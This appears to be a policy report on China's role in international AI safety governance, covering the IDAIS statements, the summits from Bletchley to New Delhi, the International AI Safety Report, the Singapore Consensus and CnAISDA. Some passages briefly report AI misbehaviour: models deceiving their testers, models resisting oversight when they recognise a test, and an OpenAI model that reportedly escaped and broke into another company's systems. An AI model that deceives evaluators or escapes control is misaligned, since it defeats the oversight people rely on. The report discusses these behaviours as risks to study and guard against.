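- Governments should require developers of advanced models to evaluate them rigorously, let testers attack them (red teaming), and monitor them before and after release.
- Countries should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards to a finished model.

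Afterwards the group again met senior officials and executives from Chinese technology companies. The meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city, so guests could attend both.

The signatories included two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry that helps write technical standards and company commitments. They were closer to the daily work of regulation than most of the professors. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are.

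Nobody from BAAI or Zhipu signed the Shanghai statement, though both had been well represented in 2024. The United States put both on the Entity List in early 2025. Being listed does not stop anyone from signing a statement, and the choice of Shanghai institutions as hosts could explain their absence just as well. If the listings did play a part, they kept some of the people who build Chinese models out of the discussion.

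### London: a forecast with a deadline

In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The subject shifted from AI that escapes control to people who use AI to attack others. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the group's full statement in Chinese and English.

The signatories forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity", including criminal groups and individuals, would gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, or by about April 2027. They reasoned that frontier systems already do in hours programming work that takes expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anyone with access to such a system could therefore attempt attacks on hospitals, power grids or financial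 markets that once needed a well-funded organisation. The signatories thought some damage was now likely because preparation had started too late.

The forecast is unusually easy to check, but it is less precise than it looks. It does not list the capabilities it covers, and "minimal capacity" is ambiguous. The official Chinese translation refers to actors with extremely limited resources, while Tsinghua's news reports refer to actors with limited technical ability. A rich gang without hackers fits only the second description. The escape of an OpenAI model in the summer of 2026 showed that a model could break into another company's systems, but not that an unskilled group could make one do so on demand.

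The two official versions differ again near the end. The English version describes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" as at stake, while the Chinese version gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is presumably a translator's error, though an awkward one in an appeal for the United States and China in particular to recognise a common threat.

The signatories wanted governments to guard against cyberattacks by strengthening critical infrastructure, building their own capacity to test models, and sharing threat information across borders. They wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, so that defenders could repair the flaws the models found before attackers could use the same models. They also wanted developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models.

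The biological threat was developing more slowly. The signatories wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and a system of graded oversight levels like those laboratories use for dangerous germs. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, they proposed removing dangerous biological information from the training data. Users can remove most other safeguards, but a model is less able to help with material it never learned. The signatories said this would slow the spread of the knowledge but would not be a lasting solution.

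### The five statements compared

| Subject | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Governments should define them and shut down systems that cross them | Five specific lines | Early-warning thresholds before a model reaches a line | Global lines that others can verify | Thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities |
| Verification | Independent audits of developers | International audit of national rules | Research on ways for states to check developers and each other | International body to coordinate checks | National capacity to test models |
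| Emergency preparedness | Rapid shutdown; records of incidents | No separate plan | National authorities, tripwires and a global contingency plan | Monitoring after release | Stronger infrastructure; shared threat information |
| Research funding | At least one third of AI research budgets | At least one third | Global funds worth "a significant fraction" of AI research spending | Work on systems that are safe by design | Public money for safety and resilience, with no fixed share |
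| Deception by models | No separate demand | Fifth red line | Covered by the Beijing lines | Main subject | No separate demand |
| Cyber and biological misuse | Fear of terrorists with AI-designed weapons | Third and fourth red lines | Malicious use in general | Not among the three main demands | Main subject, with measures for each |

Over time, the amount of funding the scientists requested became less definite, while the technical measures became more specific. Loss of control was the main fear in Shanghai, but in London the scientists mentioned it only as one of the later risks that cyberattacks should warn people about. Rival governments can discuss misuse by criminals and terrorists more easily, because neither has to admit that its own laboratories might lose control of anything. But the signatories may simply have thought cyberattacks were more urgent, as the forecast suggests.

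### How the demand for proof of safety changed

Suppose a company has trained a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and wants to release it.

Under the Oxford proposal, a developer would have to show regulators, during training and again before release, that its model would not cross a red line. The English wording is "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction". The Chinese version is stricter, because developers must prove this to get the regulator's approval, which amounts to a licence. Neither version specifies what would count as proof.

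The Beijing statement explicitly put the burden of proof on the company and gave three examples of acceptable evidence: rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These differ greatly in strength. Proofs were still out of reach for large modern networks when Wu and colleagues examined the question in 2020, so in practice the company would have run tests.

In Venice the scientists accepted that testing alone gives only a rough picture of a model. A company whose model fell below the early-warning thresholds would need little more than limited tests. If the model exceeded them, the company would have to write a safety case, which the scientists defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the model was safe. Outside auditors would examine the company's staff, systems and records, and a government could make it wait for independent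 experts' approval before further training or release. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, whose components they understand fairly well. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so a convincing quantitative safety case might have been impossible in 2024. A supporter of the Venice statement could reply that this is a reason not to release such a model.

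The Shanghai discussion made the company's position harder. If models can deceive the people who test them, a good test result is weaker evidence than it seems, and the company has to look for signs of deception as well as dangerous skills. The signatories' interest in safe design follows from this, since confidence in a system that is safe by construction depends less on tests that the system could manipulate.

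The London measures would be the easiest for the company to satisfy. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for cyber capabilities, and this model would probably exceed them. That would trigger testing and a delay under a "legal compact" rather than a voluntary promise. Trusted defenders would use the delay to repair the flaws the model had found. The company could then release the model to verified users without having to prove that it was safe in general.

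The London standard is lower than the one in Venice, although the London signatories did not withdraw the earlier demand and described their measures as necessary but insufficient. It is also more likely to work, because a government laboratory can measure how well a model attacks a computer, while nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will never do so. The delay matters most for open-weight releases, which a company cannot take back, so the demand directly affects leading Chinese developers.

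### Do the same few people keep signing?

Twenty-five people working in mainland China signed at least one of the statements from the first four meetings, and 14 of them signed only one. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four. Fu, Xue, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang each signed three. These six people account for 20 of the 44 Chinese signatures.

Eight of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai had not signed before, and several were younger technical researchers such as Pan Xudong, who tests whether models can copy themselves. Nineteen of the 25 had signed neither the 2023 extinction statement nor the *Science* paper. IDAIS has therefore brought in more new Chinese scientists than the open letters did, though the group was very small to begin with.

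Senior members Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Tse also sit with Bengio and Russell on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a separate document on safety research. When two such texts agree, it may be only because the same people were involved in both.

The organisers do not discuss repeat signing in their account of the series. They present IDAIS as a meeting of leading scientists, and the format depends on the participants' prominence, because a minister is more likely to receive three Turing Award winners than 300 doctoral students. Participants also find it easier to speak frankly across a political divide when they already know each other. Noema, a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, compares IDAIS to the Cold War conferences where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize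 in 1995. The institute co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the comparison is not a neutral one. It also sets a high standard for IDAIS, because the earlier scientists are remembered for the arms control treaties that followed.

The organisers also keep in contact between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a seminar with Yao and others.

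### What governments took up

No government has adopted the five Beijing red lines as a set, and none has agreed to spend a third of its AI research budget on safety. The proposed international audit, global contingency plan and verification funds do not exist either. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, which shows that officials have read them.

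Several existing rules resemble the demands, but most have other origins. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Negotiators settled the outlines of that law in December 2023, before the Beijing meeting. China had required companies to register public chatbots with the internet regulator since August 2023, before IDAIS existed, mainly out of concern about what the chatbots might say. Sun Chenghao of CISS has also called Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons a red line, but it limits what governments may do with AI, while the Beijing red lines limit what AI systems may be able to do.

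Influence on China is more plausible where signatories took part in the work. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led the release of a new framework of company safety commitments. ITHome reported that the framework added the prevention of frontier AI risks and international cooperation to an earlier version. Two of the academy's staff had just signed the Shanghai statement. The framework must have been ready before the scientists finished the statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. More likely, the same people contributed the same ideas to both documents.

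The clearest echo came a year later, in the chair's statement from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese hosts called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems, and for AI to stay always under human control. They also warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure, as the London signatories had done three months earlier. Xi used similar language at the conference and, in remarks quoted by MIRI, called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". The science ministry's norms had already called for human control in 2021, and the State Council had asked officials to prepare for AI emergencies in 2017. IDAIS therefore did not introduce these ideas, though it may have made them more urgent to people who already held them.

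Singer and colleagues argue in their Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems and take a different form in each. The Chinese record fits that description. Officials took up warnings, monitoring and emergency response, which strengthen the state's own supervision of AI, but not foreign audits or penalties for countries that fail them.

Governments elsewhere also have priorities other than safety. A UN meeting on AI governance in the summer of 2026 followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group that ranked help with building AI capacity first.

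## Chinese seats at summits, on expert panels and in scientific reports

The IDAIS scientists represented only themselves, so they could publish anything they agreed on. Chinese officials had less freedom at the international AI summits that began in November 2023, where they spoke for their government in a process that foreign governments had designed. China has signed only some of the summits' texts.

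### Why Britain invited China

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, planned the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, as a meeting about frontier AI. In September 2023 James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed that China would be welcome. He argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology (HuffPost UK, *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*). Sunak defended the invitation in similar terms a week before the summit (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

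News had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to label China a threat. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to cancel the invitation. In a letter quoted by The Independent, she wrote that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control, and that nobody could reasonably expect it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit.

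Jonathan Berry, the AI minister, replied that the summit would cover safety, not innovation, which Britain would share only with allies, according to City AM's *UK minister*. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a government that explains how it tests a model for dangerous abilities also reveals something about what models can do. But Truss's objection was weak for this summit, because it produced nothing binding for China to break.

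### Two days at Bletchley

The official attendance list, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, and the companies Alibaba and Tencent. Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, led the government delegation. On 1 November he shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened its export controls on chips two weeks earlier.

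Wu told the summit that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Henshall, thought he was alluding to the chip controls. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which some Western governments and companies were becoming wary of. His delegation wanted developing countries to have more say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

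The same day, China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to test them. This went well beyond the OECD and G20 principles of 2019.

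The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response. They twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That wording suits China and many other governments, and the negotiators did not publish their drafts, so it cannot reliably be attributed to China.

On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, including for threats to national security. No Chinese ministry or company was among them.

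Wu apparently attended the meeting anyway. His ministry told journalists that he had, although he was missing from the official photograph and Britain had described the participants as "like-minded", according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry would not explain why China had not backed the testing plan. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had already suggested that some sessions might not be appropriate for China, so it is unclear whether Britain wanted China to sign. China also had reason to be cautious, because the participating governments planned to exchange test results where they could do so safely.

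Drexel did not think the summit had brought the United States and China together, and he described American chip policy as close to economic war. American diplomats had told him that when they tried to handle shared problems such as climate and space debris separately from the wider rivalry between the two countries, China put the rivalry first. Robert Trager of Oxford University was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies.

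Trager's comparison works best for AI-aided terrorism, because in the 1960s both superpowers mainly wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It works less well for loss of control, where each government would have to restrain its own laboratories. The Bletchley Declaration also lacked the inspections that came with the nuclear agreement. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment judged that inviting China had been politically difficult but right.

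### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders met online on the first day without China, which the organisers had invited only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU approved the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), so China was again outside the group that planned joint technical work.

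China attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not adopt the resulting statement. A Japanese government record, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024), lists 19 governments as the main participants. All of them except China are among the 27 countries that, with the EU, adopted the text. China's absence from this statement is stronger evidence of a refusal than its absence from the testing statement at Bletchley, because nobody had kept it out of the meeting. The reason is less clear, but Beijing may not have wanted to endorse a process whose main declaration others had agreed on the day before.

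Tencent and Concordia AI also took part in the ministers' meeting. Brian Tse told the ministers that the world needed agreed red lines, an international network to test for early signs that a model was approaching them, and plans for responding if it did. He cited the five Beijing red lines, which the IDAIS scientists had agreed on ten weeks earlier. Concordia AI published his remarks.

Beijing sent a much more senior delegate to the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended as Xi Jinping's special representative. China joined more than 60 signatories of the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. In his speech, US Vice President JD Vance attacked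 heavy regulation and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

China signed the Paris summit statement, which the United States refused to sign. This makes China look more cooperative, but the statement committed it to less on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration had. Concordia AI points out that the statement mainly promoted AI development and that the summit produced no concrete safety measures. Chinese scientists launched CnAISDA at a side event.

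The New Delhi summit in February 2026 fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, an inconvenient time for Chinese delegates. More than 80 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a voluntary closing declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Safety had become one subject among many. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a side meeting where ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD discussed how smaller states could influence AI safety. None of the main speakers represented a Chinese institution, though a single session is weak evidence of how active China was at the summit.

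| Summit | Texts China signed | Texts China did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement on safety testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | None of the government texts | Leaders' declaration and statement on safety science; ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Final statement, without the US and Britain | – |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Closing declaration, with the US | – |

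On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither China nor the United States signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), and Google and Meta did not sign either. China's absence is therefore poor evidence that it rejects outside testing in particular. Across the series of summits, however, China has signed broad descriptions of AI's risks and benefits but none of the texts on joint testing.

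### How the International AI Safety Report works

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an independent scientific report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the summit's chair in *"State of the Science" Report* (UK government, 2023). An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

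The writers first send early drafts to specialists in each subject. They then combine the chapters and send the whole draft to a group of senior scientific advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers use the comments they think appropriate. Bengio has final responsibility for the text, which contains no policy recommendations. A secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute supports the work, under procedures that Bengio and the panel agreed on, according to the UK government (2025).

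Zeng Yi was China's nominee to the panel for both the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers to the full edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. Yao, Zhang and Ng had the same roles in the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

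The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated panel members. Americans still wrote and reviewed much of the text as individuals. None of the 18 industry reviewers was a company from mainland China, although Chinese developers had by then released some of the world's most capable open-weight models. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and South Korea's Naver.

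In 2026 the writers also narrowed the report to risks from the most capable models. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because a new UN panel would cover broader questions. They grouped the remaining risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs. This brought it closer to the concerns of Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, but further from the Chinese government's emphasis on development and unequal access to AI.

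No government can veto a sentence in Bengio's report, whereas the UN climate panel's member governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Beijing therefore cannot weaken a warning it dislikes. But it has not endorsed the contents either, and Zeng's place on the report's panel does not commit Beijing to them.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore gave Chinese scientists more influence over the drafting. In April 2025 it gathered researchers to decide which AI safety problems most needed work, and published the result as the Singapore Consensus. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were on the eight-member planning committee. The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the second edition of the Consensus came out that July.

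*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14, including five members based in China: Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yao, Tse and Zhou Bowen. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, is also on the committee. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was the third lead writer, and Concordia AI staff helped run the secretariat.

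Unlike Bengio's report, the 2026 consensus had contributors from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Ant Group and Huawei, alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huawei staff took part even though the company is on the US Entity List. Staff from Chinese state-backed laboratories and from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also contributed, but nobody from the US government did. Everyone contributed as an individual, which probably made it easier for people from rival companies and countries to put their names on the same document.

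The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. In 2026 the writers added a fourth, the resilience of society, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They considered three sets of problems especially urgent:

- **Misuse.** Researchers should measure how much a model improves a would-be attacker's abilities, compared with what the attacker could do without it. They should also develop tools that let defenders find and repair software flaws faster.
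- **Open-weight models.** These were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Researchers need ways to delete dangerous knowledge from a model so that nobody can easily train it back in.
- **Models that resist oversight.** Researchers need tests that still work when a model recognises them. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people need ways to check the supervisor.

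The section on open-weight models matters most for China. At Bletchley, Wu had defended open release. The 2026 consensus recognises its benefits for research, but adds that once a model's weights are public, its risks spread internationally and irreversibly. It does not call for an end to open release. The five China-based committee members did not represent the Chinese government, but they endorsed a fuller account of the dangers than Wu had given.

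A companion report covers AI agents, which act on computer systems with little supervision. It draws on rules from China, the United States, Singapore and the EU, and sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task and that people should be able to interrupt it. The report found that some of these practices were well established, but that methods for managing many agents at once were still a research problem.

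### China at the United Nations

The Chinese government prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can count on support from many developing countries. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI. It included Zeng and Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law who has led work on a scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law.

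In its final report, in September 2024, the advisory body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The Carnegie Endowment describes the proposed panel as building on the report that Britain funded. If so, an idea from the Bletchley summit reached the UN, China's preferred forum, within a year.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

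Neither Song nor Wang signed the 2023 extinction statement or any of the first four IDAIS statements, so the UN panel has brought in people from outside the small group that appears in most of the other channels. This could spread knowledge of catastrophic risk more widely in China, or it could mean that the panel's Chinese members are less interested in the subject. The panel's mandate covers the benefits of AI as well as its risks, which is compatible with both outcomes.

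### What a seat can change

The best documented Chinese request for different wording came from Tse in Seoul. He told the ministers that the interim scientific report's section on the misuse of science covered only biology, and asked the writers to add chemistry and other dangerous fields. The full edition of January 2025 covered both chemical and biological attacks, and the 2026 edition has a section called "Biological and chemical risks".

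The order of events suggests that Tse may have had some effect, but chemical weapons were an obvious addition that other reviewers could easily have requested too. Tse also represented a private organisation, and Ng, a colleague there, was already in the writing group. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the influence of writers than for that of government nominees, who can only comment on the draft.

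Chinese participation can also bring Chinese documents into the shared evidence. The 2026 edition cites China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, as China Daily reported. Readers abroad can now learn of these documents without searching for them, although a citation does not show that the companies keep their commitments.

The meetings' influence on Beijing may matter more than Chinese influence on the meetings. Members of Bengio's panel were supposed to promote its findings at home, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*. Singer and colleagues argue that prominent Chinese figures, by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the extinction statement, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.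 Officials can respond to claims that AI safety is a Western obsession by pointing out that a Chinese vice minister signed a declaration on catastrophic harm.

Their argument is plausible but hard to test, because Bletchley came within weeks of the first IDAIS meeting and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Beijing was also interested enough beforehand to accept Britain's invitation. The summit's effect on Chinese institutions is easier to trace. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the time of the summit, and China had no equivalent body to send to meetings with them. According to Singer and colleagues, a group of internationally connected Chinese experts then began building one.

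## Building a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

China took 15 months to produce a counterpart to the institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. Chinese organisations were already doing some of the same work, but no single body represented them abroad. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, sorted the two institutes' activities into technical research and testing, standards, and international cooperation, and looked for government-linked bodies in China doing similar work. They found that BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, each did some work in all three areas. They thought Peng Cheng Laboratory a less suitable partner because of its close links to the military, even though its director, Gao Wen, had written some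 of China's starkest warnings about AGI.

### From Bletchley to the Third Plenum

Singer and colleagues found no sign of plans for a Chinese institute before BAAI's annual conference in June 2024. Several Chinese members of an AI safety panel there welcomed the idea of creating one, in reply to the physicist Max Tegmark. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

In July the Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, the party's most authoritative endorsement of the subject so far. Later commentary differed on which risks the leaders meant. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, a list close to the State Council's in 2017. A senior official from Jiangsu province called in the People's Daily for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. The explainer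 is better evidence of what the leaders meant, but the article shows that an official could read frontier risks into the decision without contradicting it.

The decision called for a system to supervise companies and did not promise an institute to study models, though some observers took it as a hint that a national institute was coming. The supervision system was slow to arrive. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was still calling for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

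### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

Several groups tried to become the national institute before the government had endorsed one. The Shanghai authorities set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024 and the Beijing authorities did so in September, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. The review found no news of the Shanghai laboratory's work after its launch. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute also appeared. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) traces one back to September 2024. That site used the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted, but listed no people or organisations.

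In a talk at the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The network's name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so the name, and probably the plan for a network, existed about five months before the launch.

A network was politically attractive because, as Singer and colleagues point out, the government did not have to choose one of several institutions that all had some claim to the role. Canada had already spread the work over several existing organisations, and France and India did the same in January 2025.

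China had still not announced an institute when the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China was not a member. DigiChina reports three explanations that observers offered in private: Chinese ministries had moved slowly, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. All three could be true, and the fear of embarrassment would help explain why months of rumours led to no announcement.

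### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its first public event on 11 February 2025, at the Paris summit. By the organisers' count, more than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online (Institute for AI International Governance, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, 2025). Xue Lan, who chaired the event, introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in talks with the other institutes. According to an attendee's account, Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, the official Chinese delegation kept a low profile at the summit.

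Much of the day was about development. The theme was progress in AI technology and its applications, and one speaker, from an industry ministry laboratory, described how AI is used in Chinese farming, business and healthcare. The foreign guests said more about catastrophic risk. Tegmark wanted powerful systems to pass safety standards before release, as new drugs do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing loss of control depends on coordination among the few countries that build frontier AI, and that a global network of safety institutes would be key.

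CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Two universities, Tsinghua and Peking University, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works.
- Three state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

Tsinghua is the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. CCID is an unusual member because it had played only a small part in international discussion of AI and works mainly on industrial development, including services for the semiconductor industry and for military suppliers. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry. CCID's military work gives a cautious foreign institute another reason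 to hesitate, in addition to BAAI's inclusion on the US Entity List since March 2025.

### The six proposals

The bilingual document from the launch contains six proposals:

1. The United Nations should be the central platform for consultation, while AI safety institutes lead discussion of shared risks and good practice. Countries should keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread of dangerous models.
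2. Countries should cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, arrange early warning of systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and spend more on safety research.
4. Research institutions, companies and governments should share information about standards, regulation and research.
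5. Governments should support an international research network, and a panel of experts to identify and assess global AI risks.
6. Leading AI countries should help developing ones to govern AI, including with shared platforms for safety tests.

The third proposal repeats much of what the IDAIS scientists had asked for in Beijing and Venice. This is unsurprising, since Andrew Yao, Xue and Zeng had helped to write or had signed those statements. The official English version includes "early warning thresholds", while the official Chinese version mentions only early warning. The English version is more demanding, because someone has to define and measure a threshold.

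The first proposal is hard to reconcile with the open-weight releases that many leading Chinese developers favour. Fu Ying, who became the association's main public advocate, defended open models in the South China Morning Post the day after the launch. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their flaws more easily. Her argument is sound for ordinary software faults, which a developer can repair in the next version, but that repair does not change a copy that a criminal has already downloaded.

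### The name and the tie to the government

The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home. That is plausible, since Chinese officials routinely describe the two as goals to balance. But the association's organisers have not always put safety first in English. The Institute for AI International Governance put development first in the English headline of its report on the launch, safety first in the closing paragraph, and development first again in an English report of March 2026. Inconsistent translation could therefore explain at least part of the difference.

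The Chinese word 网络 means "network", and Fu used "Network" in her article. Singer and colleagues suggest the founders may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The founders claimed government support from the beginning, but no official confirmed it for five months. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* called the body "semi-governmental". In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a research centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first confirmation by an official. It fits an earlier guess by Singer and colleagues that the commission was the association's patron. But support can mean anything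 from permission to funding, and Huo's statement does not establish whether CnAISDA reports to a ministry.

### Compared with the British institute

Britain set up its institute as a new part of the government, with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025 CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest based that article largely on their earlier study.

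| Function | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Tests frontier models itself | No tests of its own; CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI run theirs separately |
| Research | Has its own programme, including work on safety cases | Relies on its members' research |
| Standards | Publishes good practice on testing | Holds meetings on standards, which members such as CAICT help to write |
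| Work with other countries | Formal agreements, and joint work through the international network | Conferences, visits and closed-door meetings |

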